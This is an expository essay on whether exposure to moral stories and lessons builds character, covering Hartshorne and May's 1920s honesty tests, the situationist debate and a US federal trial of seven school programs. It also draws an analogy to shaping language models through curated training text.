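# What character education trials suggest about instilling virtue through curated exposure

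## What character education claims and how its effects are measured

Character education is teaching that aims to make pupils more honest, kind, fair or self-controlled. Schools have long done this by exposing children to stories, lessons and exemplars, which are real or fictional people presented as models of good conduct. Researchers have tested some of these efforts in large trials. Developers of AI language models now try something similar when they add accounts of good conduct to the text a model learns from. Both practices depend on whether exposure to good examples makes the learner good.

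The exposure hypothesis is the claim that encountering enough exemplary content is sufficient to improve conduct. For this to happen, the learner must encounter the material, understand its point, accept it, act on it in new situations, and keep doing so. A study can show success at one step and failure at the next. After a term of lessons, pupils may explain very well why copying is dishonest but still copy as often as before. Or they may behave well only in the classroom where they had the lessons, which is a failure of transfer, the ability to apply learning in situations unlike those in which it was taught.

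The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* describes a precedent for this breakdown from research on persuasion. The social psychologist William McGuire split the processing of a persuasive message into twelve steps, from exposure and attention through comprehension, acceptance and memory to action and finally settled habit. People must pass each step to reach the next, so a campaign that gets everyone's attention still fails if people cannot understand it, or if they find its position too extreme to accept. Losses compound quickly along such a chain. If four in five pupils get past each of the five links, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) end up behaving better for good. Accurate measurements could therefore show that a program has a strong effect on pupils' understanding but a weak one on their behavior in the playground.

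### Values and skills

The US Department of Education has described character education as a process that enables people to understand, care about and act on core ethical values such as respect and justice. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research, uses a narrower definition in its character education protocol. A program must promote a range of values that apply across many contexts, rather than one domain such as drug use, and most or all of its lessons must teach those values, either directly or through means such as role models and literary examples.

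Social and emotional learning (SEL) means teaching skills such as managing feelings, seeing another's point of view and solving conflicts. *What Is SEL?*, from CASEL, the main organization promoting the approach, groups the skills into five areas: self-awareness, self-management, social awareness, relationship skills and responsible decision-making. CASEL wants pupils to practice the skills in class as well as hear about them.

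Elias, Parker and colleagues, in *Social and Emotional Learning, Moral Education, and Character Education*, trace the difference to moral education's greater reliance on knowing the good and SEL's greater reliance on problem solving. They also argue that people need skills to act on their values. Responsibility takes time management, and honesty takes self-awareness and an ability to communicate. Some children accept the lesson and want to do the right thing, but fail to act on it because they do not know how or do not believe they can.

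The distinction is often unclear in practice. CASEL counts demonstrating honesty and integrity among its competencies, and Education Next's *Social-Emotional Learning* calls the field's terminology "a mess". But the distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. If children practice calming down in a quarrel and then quarrel less, that suggests the practice helped, but we learn little about whether hearing stories of peaceable people would have had the same effect.

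The effect of exposure is also hard to isolate because schools often combine it with other activities. The What Works Clearinghouse separates modular programs, such as a set of lessons or an inspirational speaker, from comprehensive ones, which also involve discipline, community service, staff conduct and the running of the school. When a comprehensive program works, evaluators can't tell from that result alone which component was responsible. A failure is more informative about exposure, provided that the school actually delivered the program, because pupils received the examples along with the other components.

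### The case for moral stories

The best-known modern argument for moral stories comes from William J. Bennett, a former US education secretary. His anthology, *The Book of Virtues*, appeared in 1993 and has sold almost three million copies. A shortened anniversary edition, which he prepared with his wife Elayne, reprints his original introduction (Bennett and Bennett, 2022). The introduction centers on "moral literacy", the idea that a child should know what the virtues look like in practice, how to recognize them and why they deserve admiration.

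Bennett gives four reasons for using stories. They give children specific examples of right and wrong, which he thinks courses in "moral reasoning" do not. They hold children's attention and anchor them in the history and traditions of their culture. Teaching them also renews a community's shared ideals by welcoming children into the community. Only the first two reasons bear directly on how a story might change a child, and they concern encountering and understanding the material. Bennett is more tentative about conduct. He says moral literacy will help children make sense of what they see and, "we may hope", live well.

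He presents stories as one part of character education. The introduction first lists rules, explicit instruction, training in good habits and the example of adults who take morality seriously, then adds literacy. He also expects teachers to vary the material with the child's level of comprehension. *Eleven Principles of Effective Character Education*, a guide for schools, gives stories a similarly limited role. It includes inspirational stories, along with caring relationships and real responsibilities, among the ways students come to care about values, but covers acting on values under a separate heading.

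William Kilpatrick came closer to the pure exposure hypothesis, arguing in 1992 that adults need not and should not explain the point of a moral story, because great stories work their own magic. *Does Reading Moral Stories Build Character?* (Narvaez, 2002) cites his claim and uses the education scholar Robert Nash's term "moral contagion" for the belief that readers acquire virtue simply by reading an inspiring book. Narvaez objects that readers interpret a story through what they already know, so two children may draw different lessons from the same page. Tests of whether children grasp a story's moral support her objection for younger children. She also accuses Bennett of treating readers as passive, but this criticism fits Kilpatrick much better, since Bennett's introduction also discusses habit, example and instruction. Still, a school that only reads Bennett's anthology aloud, without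 those other elements, is testing Kilpatrick's theory, regardless of what Bennett intended.

In *Moral Literacy*, a review for an ethics center, Schulman describes trying the book on her own two children at bedtime. She finds in it an old model of literature, in which a story delights, teaches through delight, and moves the reader to act through teaching. Her eight-year-old loved a comic poem about a boy who runs away from his nurse and is eaten by a lion, but did not become more obedient. The anecdote is not a trial, but it shows that a story can hold a child's attention without changing his conduct. Schulman thinks stories with real dilemmas do better than tidy ones, though only as a start to the thinking and discussion by which morality develops.

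### Learning by doing

Aristotle's account of how people become good differs from the exposure hypothesis, but the two are easy to confuse because both start early in life and involve repetition. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that moral virtue comes from habit. We learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it, and in the same way "we become just by doing just acts". Philosophers call this habituation. A child who hears a hundred stories about sharing has had exposure but not habituation, which would require the child to share repeatedly.

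Aristotle scorned people who take refuge in theory and expect it to make them good. He compared them to patients who listen attentively to their doctors but do none of the things the doctors order. He also did not think that just any practice makes people good, since playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones.

Aristotle also requires more than the right outward act. To act justly in the full sense, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. He gives the first condition, knowledge, little or no weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* explains that on this view virtue includes feelings as well as judgments, so a person of good character takes pleasure in the right things and does not have to fight contrary desires. Socrates had held that knowledge of the good was sufficient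 for virtue, but Plato and Aristotle thought that a person could know what was best and still be moved by anger or appetite to do something else.

Habituation also shows a limit of the five-link chain, which puts understanding before action. A small child can copy a kind act without knowing why it is kind, and on Aristotle's account the understanding may come later. So a trial of a program in which pupils help younger children or take on classroom duties tests something other than exposure, even if the designers call the whole program character education.

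### What a trial can show

Schools that adopt a character program differ from schools that do not. They may have keener principals or calmer pupils, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of these differences with the program's. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the program at random. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the program caused any later difference larger than chance would produce.

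Character programs are hard to assign to individual pupils because classmates share a teacher and talk to each other. Researchers therefore use cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole schools or classes to treatment or control. This makes the results less precise, because pupils in one school resemble each other, and the sixtieth pupil from the same school adds much less information than a pupil from a new one. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per cluster and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between clusters. With 20 schools of 60 pupils each and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 3.95, so the 1,200 pupils provide about as much information as 304 independent ones.

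It also matters what the control group does during the trial. In many trials, the control schools carry on as usual, which may include some character education of their own. In trials with an active control, they run a different program that takes similar time and attention. Narvaez gives a good reason to use an active control: if adults read moral stories to children and the children's character improves, the improvement may come largely from the attention and time together rather than from the moral content. A control group that hears equally engaging stories without the moral content would separate these explanations, unlike one that hears no stories.

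Researchers must also choose what to measure. The What Works Clearinghouse sorts outcomes into understanding values, caring about them and enacting them, which matches three of the links fairly well. But a count of fights can come from a school's discipline log or from a questionnaire on which pupils tally their own. The log is a behavioral measure, a record of what someone did, as opposed to what they know, say or report about themselves. The questionnaire is a self-report, and lessons in honesty and kindness teach pupils which answers adults want. Teachers' ratings have a similar weakness when the same teachers delivered the program and hope it worked. Logs can also mislead, since a school that changes its discipline policy may record fewer offenses even if pupils behave the same.

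A trial can show whether changes in conduct last only if it measures pupils again some time after the program ends. The Clearinghouse expects benefits to appear by the end of a program and to persist, yet it accepts studies that measure only at the end. It is stricter about pupils who drop out. If a study loses more than 20 percent of its sample, or if the loss differs by more than 7 percentage points between the groups, the researchers must show that the remaining groups were comparable at the start. Otherwise a program could seem to reduce bad behavior because the worst-behaved pupils had left.

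To compare results across different tests, researchers convert them into an effect size:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If the treated pupils average 53 on a kindness scale, the control pupils average 50 and the standard deviation is 15, then d = 3/15 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves the average pupil from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of the control group. The two groups' scores still overlap almost entirely. If one pupil is chosen at random from each group, the treated pupil scores higher about 56 times in 100. Some studies report g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. For outcomes such as fighting, where less is better, a negative d favors the program unless the researchers have flipped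 the sign.

A trial can easily miss an effect of 0.2. In the example of 20 schools, split evenly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.22 either way, so a true effect of 0.2 would often be reported as "no significant difference". A null result is much more informative when the margin is narrow. Unreliable measures also shrink d, because noise widens the spread of scores. The Clearinghouse accepts measures whose scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.40, and at that level a true effect of 0.3 would be measured as roughly 0.19.

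### How a language model learns

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers build it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, from the tokens before it. Midtraining is a shorter stage in which the model does the same kind of prediction on selected or specially written text. Finally, post-training uses conversations, preferences and rewards to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

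During pretraining, a single number, the prediction loss, measures how badly the model is doing:

L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

The loss depends on the probability p that the model gave to each token in the text, given the earlier ones. It is the sum (Σ) of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. A token the model confidently predicted therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while one it gave a low probability adds a lot. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, each of which slightly lowers the loss.

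Suppose a story begins "The girl found a wallet and", and the model gives "returned" a probability of 0.2 and "kept" a probability of 0.3. If the next word is "returned", that token adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Training on many stories about honest finders might raise the probability to 0.6, and the token would then add only 0.51. The same formula applies whether or not the characters are honest, so training on stories about thieves would lower the loss on those stories by making "kept" more likely. A model that accurately predicts honest characters has learned how such stories go, but it may not act honestly as an assistant. Similarly, a pupil who can recite a story's moral may not follow it, although comparing a model's training to a child's upbringing needs its own argument.

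Developers can change what the model learns to predict by filtering out some documents, repeating others more often (upsampling), or adding synthetic documents, which are articles, stories and reports that a language model has written to serve as training text. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to choose training text with values in mind: a model that has learned only to avoid a list of harms may be safer without being wise or constructive, and developers end up responding to each new failure after it occurs. The paper suggests that cultivating virtues in the model might prevent some of those failures, and it names filtering and upsampling among the methods to explore.

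## The Character Education Inquiry of the 1920s

Americans were spending heavily on character education before anyone had a good way to test it. In 1917 an anonymous businessman funded a $5,000 contest to write a moral code for children, and the next year he offered $20,000 for the best method of character education in public schools. *Character Education in the United States* (Fairchild, 2006) reports that educators in almost every state put considerable work into programs as a result, though the first contest had mainly shown how little anyone knew about the subject.

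Psychologists disagreed about whether learning transfers from one situation to another. Most educators thought that a child who learned honesty in class acquired a trait that would carry over to home and the playing field. Edward Thorndike, the leading educational psychologist of the time, was among those who thought people learn particular habits for particular situations. If he was right, a teacher who got students to be honest on a spelling test could not count on them to be honest in a ball game.

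In 1924 the Institute of Social and Religious Research, with money from John D. Rockefeller, appointed Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, to study the question. Their Character Education Inquiry ran for five years at Teachers College, Columbia University, in a division that Thorndike directed. It produced three volumes between 1928 and 1930. For the first volume, on deceit, they tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. The pupils came from expensive private schools, crowded immigrant districts, a small village and an orphanage, among other places.

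### Concealed tests

Hartshorne and May wanted to record what children did when they thought nobody would find out. They drew up ten requirements for a good test, including that it should resemble ordinary school life, arouse no suspicion and tempt a child no more than everyday life does. Another was that the examiner should avoid deceiving children in order to detect their deception. They admitted that no technique met all ten. Their first idea was to give neighboring pupils slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. They gave this method up because they could not tell who had copied, even with a seating plan.

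The "duplicating technique" worked better. In one version, an examiner from the Inquiry took the teacher's place and gave the class a vocabulary test of 120 multiple-choice items. The researchers copied every pupil's answers. At a later session, the examiner handed back the unmarked originals with an answer key and left the pupils to score their own work unsupervised. The researchers then compared each paper with its copy. If a pupil had 62 right answers on the copy and 75 on the returned paper, they knew that the pupil had changed or added 13 answers. They could therefore tell whether each child had cheated and by how much.

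The researchers devised 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. Some classroom tests were puzzles to be solved with eyes closed. In one of them, the odds of succeeding three times in a row without peeping were 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, they gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, apparently left over from a puzzle the class was not using. They had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they knew who had kept the dime. They measured lying partly by asking pupils whether they had cheated on the earlier tests.

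The second volume covered service and self-control. In one test of service, pupils received a pencil case with ten articles in it and could give any of them to children who had none. The giving seemed anonymous, but secret marks on the articles identified the donors. In a test of self-control, each pupil took a long series of written tests with a small combination safe on the desk. The safe held a penny for anyone who could open it, but pupils were not to touch it until the end. The examiner checked six times whether the dial had moved.

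These measures were strictly behavioral, and few later evaluations of character programs have worked as hard to measure behavior. Hartshorne and May acknowledged that the measures could not show why a child acted, calling motivation relevant but "another problem".

### Moral teaching and moral knowledge

Children enrolled in Sunday school behaved more honestly on the tests than children who were not, and they were more cooperative. Members of organizations that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as non-members, but members of boys' and girls' clubs did somewhat better than other children on the service tests.

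None of these comparisons shows what the teaching did, because Hartshorne and May compared groups that already existed. Honesty was related to intelligence and to the social and economic position of the home, so a Sunday school that taught nothing could still have had the more honest pupils. Conversely, if parents signed up their most troublesome sons for a club, it might have helped them and still appeared useless. Hartshorne and May read too much into such comparisons when they concluded that children inherit a weak resistance to temptation. They also reported differences in cheating by race and nationality among groups whose schooling and living conditions differed. Randomized evidence came later, from studies such as the United States federal trial of seven school programs.

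Hartshorne and May also asked whether children who knew more about right and wrong behaved better. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes their pencil-and-paper tests, in which pupils identified their duties, chose the best response to a situation, and decided whether a character's misdeed was excusable. The researchers calculated correlations between these scores and conduct. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If moral knowledge restrained cheating, the correlations should have been strongly negative. For pupils who padded their scores on a speed test, they ranged from +0.03 to −0.18.

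Fairchild quotes the researchers' later conclusion that there was "no specific relation between moral knowledge and conduct". Their earlier figures suggest a weak relation rather than none, since the correlations with cheating from an answer sheet were somewhat larger and one reached −0.40. The tests may also have understated the link, because the researchers had trouble deciding which answers were right. They began with the majority views of sixty graduate students in education but overruled them on some items. In one item, a boy named Henry sees a bully strike a smaller child and knocks the bully down. Of the graduate students, 45 percent thought Henry was right and 13 percent thought he was simply wrong, but Hartshorne and May gave full marks for "wrong". A child could therefore lose points for disagreeing with two professors, which is weak evidence of whether that child would cheat.

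The researchers tried to improve the tests by selecting the questions that best separated 25 very honest pupils from 25 very dishonest ones. These questions separated the two groups well, but the honest pupils came from a private school with an unusually good moral tone and the dishonest ones from an institution for children from broken homes. When the researchers tried the same questions on the most and least honest pupils in a new population of 500, the difference fell just short of their threshold for ruling out chance. The questions had apparently picked up differences between the two institutions more than differences in honesty.

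### The influence of classmates

The researchers then repeated the analysis using each classroom's average scores for moral knowledge and conduct. Many of the correlations became much stronger.

| Moral knowledge test | Conduct measured | Correlation among pupils | Correlation among class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best response | Cheating with an answer sheet | −0.18 | −0.80 |
| Judging provoked misdeeds | Cheating with an answer sheet | −0.15 | −0.53 |
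| Tracing causes and effects | Cheating with an answer sheet | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Recognizing duties | Helpfulness, as teachers estimated it | +0.26 | +0.69 |
| Tracing causes and effects | Helpfulness, as teachers estimated it | +0.24 | +0.71 |

Averaging alone does not produce this pattern. Hartshorne and May illustrated this with a pack of cards. If you write each pupil's two scores on a card, shuffle the pack and deal it into piles, the averages of the piles will correlate as weakly as the individual scores did, apart from chance variation. Real classrooms must therefore differ from random piles in some way that affects both knowledge and conduct.

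Age did not explain the difference, and intelligence explained only part of it. With intelligence held constant, the correlation of −0.80 shrank only to −0.73, but the correlation of −0.53 shrank to −0.20. Hartshorne and May concluded that something shared by classmates, such as a group tradition, a teacher or the school system, raised both the standards children professed and their conduct, without the children connecting the two. They therefore doubted that the better conduct counted as "growth in character". A boy who behaves honestly because his class does may stop when he changes schools.

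This evidence is suggestive but thin. Each correlation in the table is based on 12 to 16 classrooms, and the researchers called the figures adjusted for intelligence "highly unreliable". They did not adjust for family background. Classmates usually live near each other, so some of the apparent influence of a class could come from the neighborhood.

Even so, the finding shaped Hartshorne and May's advice. They wrote that merely urging children to be honest, or discussing ideals of honesty, however emotionally, had "no necessary relation to the control of conduct". They still thought ideals worth teaching, but suspected that the usual methods did little good and might do some harm. They advised schools instead to give pupils regular opportunities to practise honesty and cooperation successfully, and to build a group morale that supported such conduct. The situations should gradually become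 more complex, they thought, so that general principles could emerge from practice. This is closer to Aristotle's habituation than to Bennett's anthology, though neither man thought that practice in one setting would automatically carry over to others.

Hartshorne and May's advice went beyond their evidence. They had not randomly assigned some schools to exhortation and others to a better school life, and they acknowledged that they had run no conclusive experiments on the question. They also reported that suitable teaching could make pupils more helpful to one another, at least for a time. Later trials that changed the school environment tested their recommendation more directly.

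Character education lost its prominence in American educational writing for about fifty years after the Inquiry, and Fairchild attributes much of this decline to Hartshorne and May. Teaching practice may have changed less, since reports from schools of the period suggest that teachers kept combining direct moral lessons with less direct methods.

### How specific honesty is

The Inquiry's most famous claim was that honesty is not a single trait, which Hartshorne and May called the "doctrine of specificity". They argued that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child sees what the act implies. They remarked that many boys have one vocabulary for Sunday school, another for the dinner table and a third for the alley, and never mix them. The figure usually quoted from their work is an average correlation of about 0.23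 between pairs of honesty tests, so a child's result on one test accounts for only about 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in results on another.

A low correlation between single tests does not rule out stable differences between children. In a hypothetical school, half the pupils cheat on 30 percent of opportunities and the other half on 70 percent, with chance deciding each occasion. Although this difference is large and stable, a pupil who cheats on Monday has only a 58 percent chance of cheating on Tuesday, against 50 percent for a pupil chosen at random. The correlation between the two days is 0.16, which is lower than the Inquiry's figure.

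Now give every pupil 20 opportunities. The more honest pupils will cheat about 6 times on average and the others about 14 times. Only about one in twenty of the more honest group will cheat ten times or more. If the researchers gave the school another 20 opportunities, the correlation between the two totals would be about 0.79. The general formula for the correlation between two averages of k tests is

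R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between single tests. With r = 0.16 and k = 20, this gives 3.2/4.04 ≈ 0.79. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from a psychology textbook, explains the reason: people vary around their usual level from one occasion to the next, and the variations tend to cancel out in an average. For anyone evaluating a school program, this is a reason to measure conduct many times. A single chance to cheat is a noisy guide to how honest a pupil usually is.

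The Inquiry's own batteries are consistent with this. Its set of service tests had a reliability of at least 0.80, meaning that pupils' scores would agree closely with their scores on an equivalent set. J. B. Maller, one of Hartshorne and May's co-authors, questioned the strong conclusions about specificity soon after they appeared. Roger Burton returned to the issue in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). He dropped the tests with reliabilities below 0.70, because low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with others. Among the remaining tests, he found a modest general factor, a common tendency to resist temptation across situations.

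Burton's result weakens the claim that honesty is only a set of particular habits, but the factor could reflect more than honesty. Brighter children cheated less, perhaps because they had less to gain from an answer key, and this alone would produce some agreement among classroom tests. A teacher also could not use a general tendency to predict which pupil will keep the dime tomorrow. Hartshorne and May were right that conduct varies greatly between situations, but they were wrong to infer that children have no general tendencies.

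### The argument against virtues

About seventy years later, the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used the Inquiry to challenge Aristotle's picture of character. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* traces most of their case to the Inquiry and three experiments on adults. Stanley Milgram found that many people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Alice Isen and Paula Levin found that people who had just discovered a dime in a telephone booth were much more likely to help a passer-by. John Darley and Daniel Batson found that seminary students in a hurry often walked past a man slumped in a doorway.

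Doris starts from the idea that a virtue must show itself across different kinds of situations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, a temperate person should be temperate time after time in restaurants, and also at home, at airports, with friends and alone. Doris accepts that people often behave the same way when the same kind of situation recurs, but he denies that most people behave consistently across different kinds. The low correlations between honesty tests are part of his evidence. On his view, a pupil may be reliably honest when marking schoolwork without being an honest person in the broad sense. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. He thought people see them everywhere because they overestimate the person's influence on behaviour and underestimate the influence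 of circumstances.

Defenders of virtue ethics reply that Aristotle never expected most people to be virtuous. Full virtue takes years of habituation and a firm character, so the theory predicts that schoolchildren will lack it. This reply protects the theory, but it also suggests that a school is unlikely to produce virtuous pupils by the end of eighth grade.

They also object that the tests recorded acts but not the reasons for them. A pupil who leaves the dime alone for fear of being caught is not honest in Aristotle's sense, and one who keeps it may think it came with the puzzle. If children understood the situations differently from the researchers, some of their apparent inconsistency might disappear. Hartshorne and May had tried to guard against this by requiring that a child who took money feel it was stealing, but they could not observe what the child thought.

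However, virtue ethicists cannot set aside evidence about how people behave, because their theories depend on empirical claims. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, counts at least ten empirical claims about people's actual states and abilities in Aristotle's short discussion of bravery alone.

The statistical reply is stronger against Harman than against Doris. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that traits predict single acts poorly but predict a person's typical conduct over long periods very well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that traits are an illusion. But Doris can accept stable averages and still point out that a virtue is supposed to require more than that. Most people would hesitate to call someone honest who returns nine lost wallets and keeps the tenth, even though that is a very good average.

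## The United States federal trial of seven school programs

Character education regained ground in American schools during the 1990s, and by the early 2000s public funding for it had again outpaced the evidence that it worked. *Social and Character Development Research Program National Evaluation* (Burghardt, Kalb and colleagues, 2004) counted fourteen states that required it and fourteen more with laws encouraging it. By 2002, 47 states had federal grants for it. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which supported these programs, also directed educators to rely on scientific research when choosing them, but few rigorous trials existed.

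The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, organized this trial with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It paid seven research teams to introduce one program each and hired a contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, to measure pupils the same way at every site. The teams randomly assigned 84 elementary schools in six states to receive a program or to carry on as usual. Mathematica followed more than 6,000 pupils from the start of third grade in fall 2004 to the end of fifth grade in spring 2007.

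Ruby and Doolittle (2010), in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development*, found no evidence that the programs improved pupils' social and character development, whether analyzed together or individually. Ruby said the consistency of the findings surprised him. Some of the programs had done well in earlier studies, and reviews that pool hundreds of school programs report benefits on average.

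### What pupils did in the programs

*Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010) lists the seven programs: the Academic and Behavioral Competencies Program, the Competence Support Program, Love in a Big World, Positive Action, Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies (PATHS), the 4Rs (Reading, Writing, Respect, and Resolution), and Second Step. Together, they drew on character education, social and emotional learning, violence prevention, and behavior management.

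Love in a Big World relied heavily on stories. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Love in a Big World*, teachers used stories to introduce good character traits and show how people use those traits. Pupils spent 30 weeks reading, writing and talking about traits such as honesty, responsibility and self-control. They also had assemblies, service projects, motivational morning announcements and a scheme for recognizing one another's good conduct.

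Positive Action, which the teacher and school administrator Carol Allred began developing in 1977, gave pupils a 15-to-20-minute lesson four days a week, or about 140 lessons a year. The lessons covered self-concept, health, managing oneself, getting along with others, honesty and self-improvement. According to *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, the whole course teaches that good thoughts lead to good actions, good actions to good feelings, and good feelings to more good thoughts. The idea is that a child who notices that helping someone feels good will want to do it again. Outside the lessons, schools also set up ways to recognize good behavior and offered classes to families.

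The North Carolina team used Making Choices, a course in solving social problems. It was much closer to SEL than to Bennett's anthology, and its designers hoped to stop early aggression from growing into delinquency.

The trial can show whether regular lessons about good conduct, along with some practice and ceremony, make a difference to pupils over three years. It can't isolate the effect of good examples because the seven programs differ so much.

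### How the evaluators measured pupils

Mathematica surveyed the pupils five times. Its assessors read a questionnaire aloud to groups of 15 to 20 children in sessions of about 50 minutes. Teachers rated each pupil, and parents or other caregivers filled in a separate form. The children's scales listed in *Social and Character Development Multi-site Evaluation* (2004) included altruism, empathy, beliefs about aggression, the child's own aggression, bullying by others and feelings of safety at school. The evaluators chose 20 outcomes in four areas: social and emotional competence, behavior, academic performance and perceptions of the school climate.

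The trial did not give children a chance to steal a dime or copy from an answer key, as Hartshorne and May had done. Most of its evidence on conduct comes from reports by children and adults. In *Meeting the Challenges of Longitudinal Cluster-Based Trials in Schools*, Lewis, DuBois and colleagues (2016) worry that people tend to give approved answers. That bias would make an ineffective program look effective, so it can't explain why Mathematica found no effect. Reports could also err in the other direction, because a child who learns that leaving someone out of a game is bullying may report more bullying while doing less of it.

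### What changed in the schools

The programs did reach the classroom. Over the three years, 68 to 72 percent of teachers in program schools reported using an activity related to one of the school's character goals, compared with 20 to 36 percent in control schools.

The adults changed much less. Sparks reports that the programs had no effect on teachers' attitudes or practices, such as modeling polite behavior or giving pupils a part in decisions. Schools did not use schoolwide strategies more, either. Teachers in program schools felt more support from their pupils during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared by the third.

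Linda McKay, a former adviser to the federal character education grants, responded to the results by saying that character education has to be a process for the whole school. The seven programs aimed at that, but they mostly added lessons and activities, while teachers treated pupils as before. The trial therefore tested Hartshorne and May's advice to improve the life of the school less thoroughly than the word "schoolwide" suggests. It was a better test of whether more character lessons are enough, which makes it unintentionally useful for assessing the exposure hypothesis.

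A null result can also mean that schools delivered a program badly. The researchers checked this and found that schools that followed their program closely had no better results than schools that did not. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the trial did not randomly assign how well schools implemented their program. But a principal who gets every teacher to follow a program is probably good at running a school in other ways. That should have made the well-implemented programs look more effective than they were, yet they still showed no benefit.

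In its report, the Social and Character Development Research Consortium (2010) stressed that the control schools used many character education activities as "standard practice", though fewer than the program schools. Greta Massetti, an investigator at the Buffalo site, likewise said in On Board's *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010) that schools there shared common strategies whether or not they were in the study. The trial compared more character education with less, so it provides little evidence about schools that give up the subject altogether.

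### Counting the significant results

Twenty outcomes, three years and seven programs give researchers a great many chances to find something. By convention they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A program that does nothing will therefore still produce a significant result in about one test in twenty. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false positive in 20 tests is

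1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About half of these false positives will look like benefits and half like harms. Over three years and 60 tests, a program with no effect has a 78 percent chance of showing at least one significant benefit (1 − 0.975⁶⁰), which its developers could truthfully advertise.

A better approach is to count all the significant results and compare the total with what chance would produce. Ruby and Doolittle's counts look like this:

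| Analysis | Tests | Significant results | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs together, year by year | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Each program, year by year | 420 | 16 | 21 |
| Each program, growth over the whole period | 126 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Subgroups by gender, year by year | 54 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Subgroups by initial risk, year by year | 270 | 41 | 13.5 |

Of the 16 significant results for single programs, 9 were beneficial and 7 harmful. Of the 6 in the growth analysis, 2 were beneficial and 4 harmful. These counts are very close to what seven programs with no effect would produce. The growth analysis of all the programs together found nothing significant.

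The subgroup rows are harder to dismiss because both contain more significant results than expected by chance, with three times as many in the row for initial risk. The programs may have affected some kinds of children, but a significant result can reflect harm as well as benefit, and Ruby and Doolittle concluded that the programs did not improve outcomes for specific subgroups. The tests also measured the same children in successive years, on outcomes that tend to rise and fall together, so one unusual school could produce several significant results at once.

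### Gains and harms in Love in a Big World

In its first year, Love in a Big World appeared to make pupils more altruistic and more supportive of their teachers. By the third year those gains had disappeared, and its pupils scored worse than control pupils on engagement with learning, feelings of safety and positive orientation to school. The first and third years' results, read separately, could have led to opposite recommendations about the program.

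These three results are almost half of the seven harmful ones in the year-by-year analysis of single programs, but their concentration could be due to chance. If the 20 tests were independent, a program with no effect would show three or more harms in a given year about 1.3 percent of the time. Across seven programs and three years, the probability of seeing this at least once is about 24 percent. The three outcomes are also closely related. A child who has come to dislike school will probably report less engagement and may feel less safe, so one real or accidental shift in mood could have produced all three results.

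The two first-year gains warrant the same skepticism. Pupils could have liked the program when it was new and tired of it by fifth grade, but the pattern could also be noise. Sparks saw no net effect overall.

The program's founder, Tamara Fyke, took the results seriously. "A lot of what I was doing was intuitive," she said. She had put the program on hold, partly because it had lost its funding in the recession, and said she might shift from school initiatives to media and the internet.

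### What 84 schools can rule out

The trial assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils, so its sample of six thousand pupils is less able to detect effects than its size suggests. If a popular bully moves away from one of the program schools, dozens of pupils there may report feeling safer, and their answers will count toward the program's measured effect. The usual correction for this is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of pupils in the same school.

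Suppose the trial had 71 pupils in each of its 84 schools and, for illustration, that 5 percent of the variation in scores lay between schools (ρ = 0.05). The design effect is then 1 + 70 × 0.05 = 4.5, so the 6,000 pupils provide about as much information as 1,330 independent ones. Surveying more children in the same schools would hardly help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of schools divided by ρ, or 1,680, however many pupils are surveyed.

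With 1,330 independent pupils split evenly, the 95 percent margin of error on an effect size is about 0.11. A combined estimate near zero would make an average benefit of 0.2 unlikely. For a single program with 12 schools, the same calculation gives about 190 independent pupils and a margin of nearly 0.3. Mathematica planned to adjust for pupils' earlier scores, which would narrow both margins somewhat. Even so, the trial is much better evidence about the average of the seven programs than about any one of them.

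Lewis and colleagues made a similar calculation for the Chicago schools that used Positive Action. With 10 schools and ρ at 0.05, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was 0.52 or larger. Adding four schools lowered this threshold to 0.42. If ρ was 0.10, the threshold was 0.54 even with 14 schools, though most educators would be delighted with an effect half that size.

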